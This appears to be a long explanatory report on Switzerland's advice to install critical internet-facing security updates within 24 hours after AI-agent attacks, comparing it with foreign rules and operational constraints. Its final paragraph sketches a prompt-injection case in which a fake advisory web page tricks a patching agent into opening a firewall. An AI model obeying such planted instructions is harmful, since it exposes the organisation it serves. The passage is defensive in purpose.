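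The total number of agent attacks in Switzerland could be well above or below twelve. Some attacks that victims blame on agents may be the work of scripts, and an agent told to work slowly may look like a person. This uncertainty matters less for decisions about patching, because a patch that removes a flaw stops both scripts and agents from exploiting it.

### How many break-ins a prompt patch could have stopped

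If the December figures do leave out the smaller companies, attackers achieved five criminal break-ins: two at those companies, and one each at a cantonal authority, an IT service provider and an educational institution. A one-day patching deadline would have prevented a break-in only if all of the following were true:

- The attacker got in through a software flaw, not with a password or an exposed login key.
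- The flaw was in an internet-facing system, and the organisation would have recognised the patch as critical.
- The patch had been available for more than a day when the attacker got in.
- The organisation hadn't installed it.

Assuming Lugano is the educational institution in the count, the first condition holds there, and the form system was clearly internet-facing. Whether the remaining conditions hold is unknown. For the other four break-ins, BACS hasn't even said how the attackers got in. Prompt patching could therefore have stopped anywhere from none to all five of the break-ins.

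Constantin quoted Schütz as saying that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, but this leaves many possibilities open, because the weakness can be a password in BACS's own examples. The phrase "known vulnerabilities" doesn't guarantee that a patch existed either.

If patches did exist, only break-ins through flaws whose patches were between one and 14 days old would directly support a one-day limit over a 14-day one. The attackers in Switzerland may have relied mostly on older flaws, which made up most of those that Verizon found under almost constant attack.

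Attacks on five cantonal authorities and two financial companies failed, and BACS hasn't said why. These organisations may have installed a patch that was missing where attacks succeeded. They may also have had stronger passwords, fewer exposed systems or staff who spotted the attack in time.

BACS could answer much of this without naming anyone. For each case, it would need to say how the attackers got in, when they did so and, if they used a flaw, when the patch was released. Even a total, such as "two of five attacks used flaws for which a patch had been available for more than a day", would give companies a much better idea of what the 24-hour limit might have achieved.

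## What the 24-hour advice says and how it compares

BACS's patching advice is one sentence, the second of six recommendations at the end of the 24 November notice. The English and German versions differ on when the 24 hours start, and companies following the advice have to decide several other points themselves.

### When the 24 hours start

In English, BACS recommends installing critical security updates for systems accessible via the internet "as soon as possible, but no later than 24 hours after release". Its German wording, "spätestens nach 24 Stunden" ("after 24 hours at the latest"), does not say when the 24 hours start. In the French-language trade press, ICTjournal's *C’est officiel* (2026) also omits the starting point, giving the limit as "dans les 24 heures" ("within 24 hours").

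The difference matters if nobody reads the maker's advisory straight away, or if an IT provider takes two days to pass an update on. A company relying on the German text could start counting when it first hears about the update. Counting from release is more sensible, because attackers can study a patch as soon as it is out, and a period that starts when the customer notices would leave the least attentive companies exposed for longest. Because this is advice, the English wording is the best evidence of what BACS meant, though a court couldn't rely on it if the sentence were in a statute, since English isn't an official language in Switzerland.

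BACS also asks companies to take all six measures "without delay" in the English version, but the German version uses "zeitnah", which is closer to "soon". The usual German for "without delay" is "unverzüglich". The difference hardly affects patching, which has its own 24-hour limit. The other five measures have no deadline, so a company that scheduled its first security test for February could probably call that "zeitnah", but not "without delay".

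The recommendations also differ in how much discretion they give companies. BACS advises companies to restrict access to exposed systems "where possible" and to keep access rights low "wherever possible", but to protect logins "without exception". The sentence on patching has no wording that either allows exceptions or rules them out. CERT-In, by comparison, attached "where feasible" to its 12-hour limit.

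BACS has usually been less specific about timing. In its half-year report of March 2026, BACS (2026) called it important to install security updates "régulièrement" (regularly) on devices exposed to the internet. On 2 December, eight days after the notice, Netzwoche reported that BACS recommended updating software and systems "regelmässig" (also "regularly"), using two-factor authentication where possible and connecting systems to the internet only when necessary. A company that patches once a month is patching regularly but could leave a critical flaw open for weeks.

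BACS probably hadn't dropped the 24-hour limit by December. Nothing in Netzwoche's article suggests that it had, and the article was summarising a report by the public broadcaster SRF, whose audience includes home users with no IT department. But a manager who saw only the December version wouldn't have learned that there was a limit.

### What the advice covers and leaves open

BACS addresses the six recommendations to "companies in Switzerland". Taken literally, this leaves out cantonal authorities, which accounted for six of the twelve reports that La Télé's *Cyberattaques liées à l’IA en Suisse* (2026) listed on 6 December. However, in the text above the list, BACS also urges operators of critical infrastructure to act, so it presumably meant the list for them too.

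BACS writes that agents exploit known vulnerabilities in software and in systems "connected to the internet", but it applies the 24-hour limit only to the narrower group of systems "accessible via the internet". An office laptop is connected, but outsiders normally can't reach it. The limit therefore doesn't cover a critical update for its browser, even though an attacker could exploit the browser by getting an employee to click on a link. The advice also sets no deadline for patching a database that only the company's own web server can reach, although an intruder who takes over the web server can then attack the database.

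BACS doesn't define "critical" either. A company could use the maker's label, as Australia does, a CVSS score of 9.0 or higher, or its own estimate of the risk, as the card industry permits, and these tests can give different results. If a flaw in a webmail server scored 8.8 and attackers were already using it, a company that went by the score could rate it only "high", leave it for the next maintenance window and claim to have followed the advice. The cautious course would be to treat an update as critical if it meets any of the three tests or if attackers are known to be using the flaw. That would mean more updates to install within 24 hours, and BACS doesn't say how many it expects companies to handle.

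BACS also doesn't say what to do about patches that were already available when it published the notice. Under the English wording, any critical update released before 23 November and still missing from an internet-facing system on 24 November was overdue. On this reading, the advice covers the entire backlog, including flaws from 2021. A company that applied the limit only to new releases may miss much of the advice's value, because attackers still use old flaws heavily.

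BACS makes no exception for weekends or holidays, so the 24 hours, as written, include them. It also doesn't mention testing, which leaves each company to decide whether to test an update first. Any testing has to fit into the same 24 hours.

Whether a mitigation counts as compliance is harder to settle. The German verb is "eingespielt", which means the update has been installed, and BACS offers no alternative in that sentence. But a system taken offline is no longer accessible via the internet, so the recommendation doesn't apply until the company reconnects it. Taking a gateway offline within 24 hours and patching it three days later, before reconnecting it, is therefore consistent with the text, and protects it during those three days at least as well as the patch would.

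An allow list is a less clear case. It blocks most of the internet, but it may still let in a partner company's addresses, which an intruder at the partner could use. BACS recommends allow lists to restrict access to exposed systems, which suggests it still regards a system behind one as exposed. A company that relies on an allow list has reduced its risk a lot but can't really say it has met the limit.

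BACS also doesn't say what to do after missing the 24-hour limit. CISA's three-day rule requires a check for a break-in when attackers are known to be using the most dangerous flaws. A company that follows only the Swiss text could patch on the fourth day, assume it was safe, and leave an intruder's account in place.

### The other five recommendations

Schütz said that agents can't enter a system that has no flaw, a remark Constantin put in a headline. It applies to both of BACS's examples, weak passwords and known vulnerabilities. The other five recommendations matter because many such weaknesses have no patch.

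Reducing the number of exposed systems works against password attacks, known vulnerabilities and zero-days, because an agent can't attack a system it can't reach. That makes it the broadest of the six. If a company finds that an old test server and a printer's web interface are needlessly reachable from outside and disconnects both, it has two fewer systems to patch within a day.

Where a system has to stay reachable, BACS suggests blocking connections from particular countries. Attackers can get around this by relaying their traffic through hacked devices in countries that aren't blocked. The March report described growing networks of hacked routers and other connected devices used this way, many of which belonged to Swiss individuals and organisations, so even a filter that admits only Swiss addresses can let in an attacker from abroad. Country blocking still stops a lot of careless scanning.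 An allow list of specific addresses is much harder to get around, but it is impractical for a public website.

Multi-factor authentication and passkeys protect against password guessing. With multi-factor authentication, an agent that guesses "Winter2026" still needs the code on the employee's phone. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on the employee's device, so there is no password to guess. BACS recommends one or the other for every internal resource that staff can reach over the internet, including webmail and VPNs. Neither does much against a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login, such as the one in the invented gateway.

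Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access rights they need. It doesn't keep intruders out, but it limits what they can do once inside, whether they came in with a password, through an unpatched flaw or through a zero-day. If the account that runs a web form can add new entries but can't read old ones, an agent that takes over the account can't use it to copy every application submitted since last year. If the form runs under an administrator's account, the agent may gain control of the whole server.

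BACS also wants companies to detect unusual behaviour by users, applications or other parts of their systems, as well as changes in data volumes. If a form server that normally sends out 50 megabytes a night suddenly sends 40 gigabytes, an alert at the first gigabyte might let someone cut the connection before most of the data is gone. Such a system should also notice the simultaneous access to all the files in Lugano. Detection doesn't require knowing the flaw, but someone, or some program with permission to act, has to respond faster than the agent works, which may be harder on a Sunday night than installing a patch.

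Regular penetration tests, in which a company or a hired specialist tries to break into its own systems, can uncover guessable passwords and missing patches. They are especially good at finding servers that nobody has put on the patching list. A company could even run the attackers' own AI agents on itself before they do. But a test only shows the state of the systems on one day. A company that tests every January and misses a critical update in March may not find out for ten months, so testing can't replace the 24-hour limit.

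Only two of the six recommendations, patching and reducing exposure, reliably keep an attacker from getting in through a known vulnerability. Each can partly substitute for the other. A company with three internet-facing systems can plausibly watch for critical updates to all of them, but one with 300 will struggle unless it first disconnects some.

### Legal force

The advice isn't binding. In the notice, BACS "recommends" the measures, cites no law and mentions no penalty. Companies, including operators of critical infrastructure, can ignore the 24-hour limit without an exemption or a written justification.

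PCI DSS and the Swiss data protection ordinance make some patching compulsory in Switzerland, but neither requires it within the 24 hours that BACS advises. Shops that take card payments must follow PCI DSS under their contracts, and it gives them a month to install critical patches. The ordinance requires private companies and federal bodies that handle personal data to keep their software up to date and close known critical gaps, but doesn't specify a number of hours.

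The ordinance could still give the advice some indirect weight. If intruders stole customer data through a critical flaw that a company had left unpatched for three weeks, an authority or a court would have to judge whether the company had taken suitable precautions, and an official recommendation to patch within a day would be an obvious point against it. The company could reply that one day was unrealistic for a firm of its size. It is hard to predict how much a court would rely on the advice, but a three-week delay would be harder to defend after 24 November than before.

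Companies can also make the 24-hour limit binding on each other. A hospital could include it in its contract with the IT firm that runs its gateway, and an insurer could make it a condition of cover. The clause would have to specify what BACS left out, especially what event starts the 24 hours, which patches count as "critical" and whether mitigations are enough. A contract that copied only the German sentence would probably lead to a dispute the first time the IT firm was late.

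### The legal duty to report attacks within 24 hours

Swiss law separately requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a cyberattack within 24 hours of discovering it. This duty extends well beyond banks and power companies. For example, VBSA's *Obligation de signaler les cyberattaques contre les infrastructures critiques* explains it to operators of waste-treatment plants.

The two limits can apply to the same incident. Suppose the invented gateway belongs to a hospital. The maker releases the patch on Tuesday, 21 April, the criminal group breaks in on Friday, and the hospital installs the patch on Monday, 27 April. On Wednesday, 29 April, at 2 p.m., an administrator finds an unknown account and signs that patient data has leaked. The hospital faces no penalty for installing the patch five days after BACS's limit, but it can face legal consequences if it doesn't report the attack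 by 2 p.m. on Thursday. If the administrator had found that the patch was missing but seen no sign of an attack, the hospital would have had nothing to report.

BACS received 264 reports in the first ten months of the reporting duty, mainly from the public sector, IT, telecoms and finance, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland battles cyber attacks constantly*. That is about 26 a month, in line with Swissinfo's *Almost one attack a day reported on critical Swiss infrastructures*. In the second half of 2025, BACS received 145 mandatory reports and 29,006 voluntary ones, according to kmu.admin.ch's *Increase in ransomware and “phishing” cyberattacks* (2026), so about one report in 200 was mandatory. BACS, abbreviated OFCS in French, wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the duty was working nine months after it took effect (OFCS 2026).

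Most of the attacks in World Radio Switzerland's summary involved website disruptions, malware and data theft. Faster patching could have stopped only some of these. Attackers often disrupt a website by flooding it with more requests than it can handle, which requires no software flaw. Malware often arrives as an email attachment. The figures don't show how many of the data thefts began with an unpatched system.

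### The Swiss advice beside other rules

Among the standing rules compared here, only India's sets a limit as short as the Swiss one. In the table, the Indian period and the American period for flaws outside the KEV catalog are assumed to start at release.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts | Trigger | Systems | Binding? | Alternative to patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACS advice | 24 hours | Release (English); not stated (German) | Critical update | Internet-facing | No | None mentioned |
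| CERT-In blueprint | 1 day; 12 hours where feasible if attackers are using the flaw | Release (assumed) | Critical flaw | Externally exposed | No | Mitigation or removing the exposure |
| Essential Eight | 48 hours | Release | Maker rates the flaw critical, or an exploit exists | Online services, internet-facing servers and network devices | Only for federal departments | Mitigation |
| BOD 26-04 | 3 days for the most dangerous combinations | KEV listing; release (assumed) for other flaws | At least three of: exposed, in the KEV catalog, automatable, total control | Exposed and internal | Yes, for US civilian agencies | Disconnecting a system can lengthen the deadline |
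| British NCSC guidance | 5 days | Release | Any update | Internet-facing services and software | No | Senior management can decide not to update |

The shortest limits are all advice, at least for ordinary companies. The American directive is the only rule in the table that binds everyone it addresses. It allows three times as long as BACS does and comes with a detailed procedure for deciding which flaws qualify. This is probably because an agency that can compel others has to set a limit they can nearly always meet, or else handle a stream of violations. BACS is giving advice, so it can ask for what it considers safe and leave each company to get as close as it can.

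CERT-In's one-day limit is more practical than BACS's because it accepts mitigations. BACS also recommends restricting access, two lines above its patching advice, but doesn't connect the two recommendations.

Now suppose the maker of a VPN gateway releases a critical patch on a Friday at 6 p.m. Swiss time. The flaw is automatable and gives an attacker total control, but nobody knows of any attacks. This timing is ordinary for a Swiss company, because 6 p.m. in Zurich is 9 a.m. in California, where many makers are based.

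Under the English version of BACS's advice, the company has until Saturday at 6 p.m. An Indian company has the same deadline but could meet it by applying a mitigation. An Australian organisation has until Sunday at 6 p.m. A US agency has until Monday, because the flaw meets three of the four American criteria even though no attacks are known. In Britain, the NCSC's five days end on Wednesday, but a firm that only needs to keep its Cyber Essentials certificate has until the Friday after next.

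If a criminal group takes two days to build an attack, as in the earlier example, it is ready on Sunday at 6 p.m. Organisations that use all the time allowed are safe under the Swiss, Indian and Australian limits, but the US agency is exposed for a day and the British company for about three. If the attack takes four days to build, as the first exploits of the PHP flaws did in October, only the British company is exposed, for one day. If it takes six hours, the attackers can get in on Friday night, before any of the deadlines, though a company that acted "as soon as possible" might still patch in time.

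BACS's 24-hour limit applies even though no attacks are known. In India, an attack reported on Friday evening would bring the deadline forward to Saturday at 6 a.m. In the United States, a KEV listing would leave the three-day deadline unchanged but add the check for a break-in.

If the Swiss company's gateway installs updates by itself, an administrator may only need to check on Saturday morning that people can still log in. If it doesn't, an administrator who is watching for the release on Friday night can disconnect the gateway then, test the update on Saturday and reconnect the patched gateway on Sunday. Few employees at an ordinary office will miss the VPN on a Saturday, so handling a weekend release this way can disrupt less work than handling one on a Tuesday morning. A hospital, where staff need remote access at all hours, can't do this unless it has a second gateway.

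If nobody is watching, the administrator reads the advisory on Monday at 8 a.m., 62 hours after release and 38 hours after the limit in the English text. Under the German text, the company could start counting then and would have until Tuesday at 8 a.m. By then, attackers would have had the patch for 86 hours.

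## How industry responded and whether a day is enough

Swiss trade outlets covered BACS's notice within a day, but in the first two weeks few companies, associations or security researchers seem to have said publicly whether they thought the 24-hour limit was realistic. Most of the evidence on whether it is realistic comes from abroad and from earlier incidents.

### Swiss reactions

On 25 November, Inside IT printed the 24-hour limit and the other five recommendations without quoting any company, association or outside expert. Netzwoche's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten erreichen die Schweiz* (2026), which came out the same morning, shortened the recommendation to "Patch-Management". ICTjournal published a French adaptation of that article in the afternoon.

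The most direct comment came from Germany, where Cornelißen (2026), in *Schweiz meldet erste Angriffe mit KI-Agenten*, treated the 24 hours as mainly a matter of organisation. A team should settle in advance who approves an update, who installs it at the weekend and how to undo it. It should also know how to disconnect a system from the internet if it can't install the patch in time. Cornelißen recommended starting with a list of every reachable system, because without one a team doesn't know where the limit applies. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a commentator and not from an operator who has tried it.

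Business groups sometimes pass on federal warnings. In October 2025 economiesuisse (2025), the main Swiss business federation, relayed one about a ransomware group that was attacking four or five Swiss companies a week, and added that no company was too small or too large to be a target. In October 2026, before the notice, Fehlmann (2026) reported in *Schweizer KMU rechnen mit noch schlimmeren Cyberangriffen* that small and medium-sized firms were increasingly falling victim to cybercriminals and feared that AI would make this worse.

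The lack of public objections doesn't mean that companies agree with the limit. It is only advice, so a firm that finds it unrealistic can ignore it without telling anyone. If the government proposed a binding 24-hour rule, business associations would have a reason to object, and they could do so during the usual consultation on the draft law.

Statements from companies that sell security would deserve somewhat less weight, since a short deadline makes their products more attractive. Some of these companies also have their own systems to patch. Swisscom (2026), which sells security services and runs telecoms networks, called AI a "risk multiplier" in a chapter title of its April threat report, seven months before BACS advised patching within 24 hours.

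### Reactions to the American three-day rule

Responses to CISA's June 2026 directive are only indirect evidence about the Swiss advice, but they show which problems people expected. VulnCheck's Garrity, for example, pointed to missing ratings that agencies need to work out their deadlines.

Results under CISA's older, longer deadlines give some reason to doubt that agencies will always meet the new ones. Bitsight, a security-ratings company, found in 2024 that organisations overall had fixed only about 40% of the flaws in the KEV catalog by the federal deadlines. Federal agencies were 56% more likely than others to finish on time. Compulsion probably explains part of that difference, but agencies also receive scans and reminders from CISA that most companies don't. BACS can neither compel firms to patch nor regularly scan every small one, so compliance with its limit is likely to be lower.

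Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure to patch quickly. The three-day rule would suit them better as a benchmark than the Swiss advice, because it defines which flaws count and an insurer can check after a claim whether a flaw met that definition. But existing cyber policies are far looser than either. Chubb, an international insurer based in Zurich, has offered policies that give customers 45 days to patch a published flaw. After that, the customer bears a growing share of the loss from an attack that uses it. Cutting that period to three days, or one, would leave many customers with much less cover than they thought they had bought, so insurers may prefer to start with a discount for firms that patch quickly.

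### Small firms, outside providers and weekends

Many small firms pay an IT provider to patch their gateways, and a critical update reaches all of the provider's customers at once. Suppose a provider looks after 200 firms with one gateway each, and a technician needs 40 minutes to update a gateway by hand. That is about 133 hours of work. Five technicians who started the moment the patch came out would each need almost 27 hours without a break, so the provider would miss the 24-hour limit. If a central management tool cut the work to five minutes per gateway, each technician would need a little over three hours.

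Central tools are also a risk, because whoever controls them can reach every customer. In July 2021 criminals exploited flaws in Kaseya's remote-management software and used it to spread ransomware through IT providers to as many as 1,500 businesses. Netzwoche reported that the Swiss cases include a successful attack on an IT service provider, but BACS hasn't said whether the attackers reached any of the provider's customers. A small firm that relies on a provider should ask how quickly the provider patches its own systems as well as the firm's.

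Firms without weekend staff will usually have some office hours within the 24 hours. If an office works from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, the 24 hours after a patch's release include no office hours only if it comes out between 5 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Sunday. That is 39 of the week's 168 hours, or 23%, and software makers probably release fewer patches then than at other times. Microsoft normally publishes its monthly batch at 7 p.m. Swiss time on a Tuesday, so a Swiss firm has the whole working day on Wednesday to install it.

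For the remaining cases, a firm can pay for someone to be on call. If, to use invented figures, this costs 500 francs a month and a break-in would cost 300,000 francs, the arrangement pays for itself once it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by two percentage points. A firm with one gateway and a website may not reduce its risk that much. Automatic updates are usually better for such a firm, since they work at night and cost almost nothing.

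Automatic updates can be very fast. In April 2020, after attackers had begun exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Sophos firewalls, the company sent a fix directly to devices that accepted automatic updates. According to the US Department of Justice, the attackers had targeted about 81,000 firewalls, and Sophos repaired its customers' devices within about two days of discovering the attack. Most owners didn't have to do anything. But many gateways install only some kinds of update automatically and leave larger ones to an administrator, so a firm needs to check which updates its device installs by itself.

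Customers of a hosted service have no server to patch. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint on servers that organisations ran themselves, but Microsoft's hosted version was unaffected. Running such a server is hard even for specialists. ICTjournal's *Cyberattaque contre l’OFIT* (2026) reported that attackers had used SharePoint flaws to compromise about 200 accounts at the Swiss federal government's IT office. The office had found no data leak at that stage. It isn't clear whether a patch was available when the attackers got in.

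Hosted services carry risks too, because a flaw at a large provider can affect thousands of customers at once, and customers still have to protect their own logins. But a ten-person firm that takes weeks to patch its own mail server seems unlikely to be safer keeping it.

### Industrial systems that can't restart

A waterworks can't restart a pump controller whenever a patch comes out. The controller may run for months without a break, and the operator may need the supplier to confirm that an update won't change how it behaves. Some controllers are so old that the supplier no longer makes patches for them. In its April report, Swisscom called the security of such systems "the elephant in the room" that was slowly becoming visible.

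BACS's 24-hour limit applies to these controllers only if outsiders can reach them over the internet, which is rarely necessary. If the pump supplier's technicians need remote access, the operator can put the controller behind a VPN gateway and allow only the supplier's addresses. The limit then applies to the gateway. Restarting the gateway interrupts remote maintenance for a few minutes, but the pumps keep running.

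An incident in Pennsylvania shows why keeping controllers off the internet matters more than patching them quickly. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa. CISA concluded that they had probably exploited poor password security and the device's exposure to the internet. The utility disconnected the system and switched to manual operation. Faster patching wouldn't have kept the attackers out, but taking the controller off the internet beforehand would have.

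Keeping a controller isolated from the office network is hard. A technician may connect the same laptop to the office network in the morning and the controller in the afternoon, or someone may add a mobile modem for convenience and forget to report it. An attacker who gets into the office network can then still reach a controller with years of unpatched flaws. Operators therefore need to monitor the connection between the two networks and look for new routes into the controller. They can leave the patches for planned shutdowns, when a failed update does less harm.

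This solution doesn't work for a few systems whose exposed part also has to keep running. For example, a hospital's only gateway might connect radiologists to urgent scans at night. The obvious remedy is to buy a second gateway, but until it arrives, the hospital has to weigh a short planned interruption to install the patch against the chance of a much longer unplanned one.

### Updates that break things

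On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. The file contained data for detecting new kinds of attack and was not a patch, but the incident is the best-known example of what can happen when an update reaches everyone before anyone has noticed a fault.

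The program expected 20 pieces of input, but the new file made it look for a twenty-first. It read memory it shouldn't have, and because it ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole machine crashed. Many machines then crashed again on every restart, so staff had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, too late for machines that had already loaded it. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program got no protection, because that setting didn't cover content files.

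A customer who could have delayed the file by two hours would have avoided the crash. Testing for two weeks would have helped no more, because the fault appeared at once on a huge number of machines. This makes a 24-hour limit easier to defend. Faults that stop a machine from starting usually become known within hours, so a company can wait part of a day for other customers' reports and still patch in time. A wait that short would miss slower faults, such as a memory leak that stops a server after a week. For those, a company needs a way to restore the old version more than it needs a longer test.

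A staged rollout limits the damage further. A company with 20 web servers might patch two at 9 a.m., check logins and payments until 11, patch six more, and finish the rest by late afternoon. If the update breaks the payment page, the company loses a tenth of its capacity for two hours. Until all the servers are patched, it could also block the most dangerous requests or send them to the patched servers.

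Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage in December 2025 that comes closer to being a case of rushed patching. Its engineers were changing how its systems inspect web requests, to protect customers against a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. They introduced the first change gradually. When an internal testing tool caused problems, they turned it off with a second change, which reached all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds and exposed an old bug. Customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic saw errors for roughly 25 minutes.

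The mistake was damaging, but it lasted 25 minutes, and the engineers could reverse it from their desks. A break-in through the React flaw could have left a customer with weeks of work. The comparison favours speed for organisations that can reverse a change quickly. An organisation that would have to send a technician to 300 sites after a failed update has more reason for caution.

### Poisoned updates and waiting periods

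An update can itself contain malicious code. On 8 September 2025, an attacker who had tricked a developer into giving up login details published malicious versions of 18 packages on npm, a public library of reusable JavaScript code. Together, the packages had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments and stayed online for about two hours. Programs that automatically fetched the newest version during that time got the malicious code, which they would have avoided by waiting until the evening.

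Incidents like this have led some experts to recommend a waiting period, or "cooldown", before installing new open-source packages. The software engineer William Woodruff looked at a small sample of ten such attacks in 2025 and found that a seven-day wait would have prevented eight of them, because the malicious version had been available for less than a week. Security companies scan new packages as they appear, so malicious code could still be discovered if everybody waited.

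The advice to wait a week before installing new package versions and BACS's 24-hour advice mostly concern different updates, although they seem to conflict. Most new versions add features or fix minor bugs, and waiting a week for those does almost no harm. When a new version removes a known critical flaw from an internet-facing website, keeping the old one is also dangerous. The React flaw became public on 3 December 2025, together with fixed versions, and Amazon saw attempts to exploit it within hours. A company with a rigid seven-day wait would have stayed vulnerable until 10 December.

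The sensible policy is to wait before installing updates, except for security fixes. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes package updates to developers, applies its waiting period to ordinary new versions but not to security updates. A package's own description isn't enough to justify an exception, since an attacker could label a malicious version "critical security fix". A developer can check for a matching entry in an independent list of known vulnerabilities, compare the new code with the old, and install only the smallest change that removes the flaw.

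Waiting is much less useful for a firewall maker's updates. The maker signs them cryptographically and distributes them itself, so an attacker has to break into the maker's systems first. If that happens, a week's delay may be far too short. Attackers put a back door into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software in the spring of 2020, and nobody disclosed it publicly until December. To avoid it, a customer would have had to delay every update for about nine months, leaving known flaws unpatched.

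### One deadline for every critical flaw

Attackers use only about 1% of published flaws, so a company that rushes to install every critical patch will spend much of its effort on flaws that nobody would have used against it. CISA's directive sorts flaws to avoid this, but BACS sets one time limit for every critical update on an internet-facing system.

Whether more sorting is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. If assessing a patch takes *t* hours, installing it takes *T* hours and the assessment shows that a share *s* can safely wait, assessment saves urgent work only when

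*sT* > *t*

If assessing a patch takes half an hour and installing it takes two hours, assessment saves time when more than a quarter of the patches can wait. It can't save time for a small firm whose gateway updates itself in ten minutes, because deciding takes longer than patching. But it would be justified for a bank that needs 30 hours of work to test and install a patch on a payment system, even if only a small share of patches can wait. The formula leaves out the harm from a wrong assessment. Including it would strengthen the case for the simple rule on quick updates.

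A simple rule also shortens arguments. An administrator who wants to restart the gateway during working hours can cite the 24-hour limit instead of having to persuade a sales manager that this particular flaw is dangerous. If every department can argue for an exception, the one that pushes hardest may get it.

The more serious risk is that a company focuses on new patches and neglects weaknesses that have no patch. According to Cornelißen, the British NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. These weaknesses included login details left in code repositories, default passwords, services without any login and badly protected programming interfaces. Italy's national response team, CSIRT Italia, had seen agents combine flaws that do little damage individually. A deadline for critical updates doesn't cover either problem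 well.

The British agency did find one advantage for defenders. Current agent frameworks produce bursts of requests and many errors, so staff who watch their logs have a decent chance of noticing an attack. A team that spends every hour on patches may have nobody left to watch the logs. The 24-hour limit should therefore not be a company's only security target, and a manager who tracks it should also track the number of exposed systems and the age of the oldest unpatched critical flaw.

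### Who patches quickly, and how

Good figures for the share of organisations that patch within a day are hard to come by. The available counts mostly start at about a week and cover systems, not organisations:

| Case | Systems | Fixed after about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange flaws, March 2021 | Nearly 400,000 mail servers | About 75% |
| PHP flaws, October 2026 | 42 million internet-facing services | About 24% (after six days) |
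| Flaws in the KEV catalog, 2025 | All kinds of systems | 30–40% |

The share fixed within one day must have been lower in each case. Still, the Exchange figures show that people can patch much faster than Verizon's average. Microsoft released the patches on 2 March 2021, and a little over 100,000 servers were still vulnerable by 9 March, according to a count it published with the security company RiskIQ. Exchange servers usually belong to organisations with an administrator, whereas many PHP sites have none. That probably explains more of the difference between 75% and 24% than the difficulty of the update does.

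Even fast patching came too late for many Exchange users, because attackers had been using the flaws before the patches came out and had left themselves ways back in that patching didn't remove. Microsoft later built a feature into Exchange that checks every hour for new mitigations and applies them automatically. This can protect a server overnight until an administrator installs the full patch in the morning.

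A company can set a strict patching deadline and still miss it. A critical flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for web applications, became public on 7 March 2017. Two days later, the security team at the American credit bureau Equifax told staff to patch it within 48 hours, as company rules required. The message didn't reach the people responsible for one exposed system, a website for disputing credit records, and a later scan missed the flaw there. Attackers began stealing data through that site on 13 May, 67 days after the patch was released, and obtained records on more than 140 million people.

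Equifax's rule would have prevented the theft with time to spare if the company had followed it. But Equifax had no accurate list of its systems and their owners, which Cornelißen told teams to start with, and it relied on a scan that missed the problem. A company that wants to meet the 24-hour deadline should therefore check the version number on each device after the update, and not assume that an unanswered email means the work is done.

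The maker of the invented VPN gateway released its patch on Tuesday, 21 April. Suppose a company has two of these gateways, with a named owner who has standing permission to install critical updates without a meeting. An automatic alert reaches the owner at 7 p.m. By 8:30 p.m. the owner has saved the configuration, patched the standby gateway and tested a login. The owner then moves a few users onto it. If nobody reports trouble by 7 the next morning, the owner switches everyone else over and patches the first gateway. The company finishes about 13 hours after the alert, and most staff notice no interruption. A company with a single gateway would need a short overnight outage to do the same work.

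None of these steps is technically difficult, but a company has to pay for the second gateway, take the time to build the list and have a manager willing to give permission before knowing what the update is. This supports Cornelißen's view for a company with a handful of exposed systems. A company with hundreds, some of them undocumented, will have to disconnect or replace many of them before organisation alone is enough.

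### AI tools for defenders

So far, AI has helped most with finding flaws and writing patches, work that happens before the 24 hours begin. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and wrote working patches for 43 of them. Each task took an average of 45 minutes. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and the browser's maker, Mozilla, fixed most of them in the next version.

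Firefox normally updates itself, so its users got these fixes with little effort. The same flow of discoveries is harder on a company that has to install each patch by hand. If a maker used to release one critical gateway update every three months and now releases one a month, the company has to accept three times as many interruptions to meet the 24-hour limit. Eventually there may be fewer flaws left to find, but nobody knows when.

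AI could also help with installation. An agent could read an advisory, search the company's list of devices for affected versions, prepare the change and run 50 login tests on a copy of the gateway. Each of these steps can take a person an hour or more, and none requires a restart. There are few published measurements of how much time agents save at this stage. The tests of finding and writing patches can't be used instead, because a patch that passes a maker's tests can still break an old program that only one customer uses.

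An agent with enough access to restart gateways and change their settings is a target for attackers. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that looks like a security advisory and trick the agent into opening the firewall. A company can reduce this risk by letting the agent prepare and test the update but not install it. A person still has to approve the installation, even on a Saturday night, but with the tests already done, that might take five minutes on a phone.
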